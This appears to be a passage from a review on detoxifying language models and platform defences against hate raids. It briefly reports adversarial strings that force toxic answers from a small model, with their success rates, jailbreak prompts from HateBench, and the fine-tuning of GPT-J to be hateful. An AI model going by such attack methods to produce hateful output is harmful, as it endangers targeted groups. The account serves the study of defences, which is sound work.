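Detoxification mainly protects people who use a language model in good faith or read its output. It does little against hate campaigns, because people or simple bots can post hateful text without a language model, as the Twitch raids of 2021 showed. Anyone who wants a model can choose one with weaker safeguards, such as Mistral-Instruct. Someone with a copy of a model can also train it to be hateful, as Kilcher did with GPT-J.

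Stronger detoxification could still make misuse harder. In one test, Coalson and colleagues added strings of text designed to force toxic answers from a small model. The strings succeeded 39–43% of the time against the ordinary model and a version trained with DPO, but 22% against a version trained with IF-Guide. That training makes abuse of this model less reliable but doesn't prevent abuse of other models.

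Open hate seems to be a smaller problem in leading models than it was in 2020, since the old HateBench prompts and jailbreaks no longer produced any from the OpenAI models that Becker and colleagues tested. The better reasons for more research are that detectors often miss insinuation and that detoxified models may work less well for some dialects and groups. Lower scores from the detector used in training would be poor evidence of progress on either problem. Researchers need people, including members of the affected groups, to judge low-scoring answers as well as high-scoring ones.

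### The case for platform enforcement

Account checks and limits on who can post may do more against a raid than a better detector, because they can work regardless of what the messages say. But they can't distinguish a hostile crowd from a supportive one, so platforms also need detectors. The studies of raids described earlier did not compare the two approaches on the same attacks, so there is no good estimate of which would protect more people for the same money.

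Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms assign more human moderators to posts about groups for which detectors work poorly, and that they hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Neither measure requires new research. But Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have been reducing moderation staff and restricting researchers' access to data since 2024. Access to data matters most for research on coordination, because outsiders can collect public messages but usually can't see account records or posts that filters have removed.
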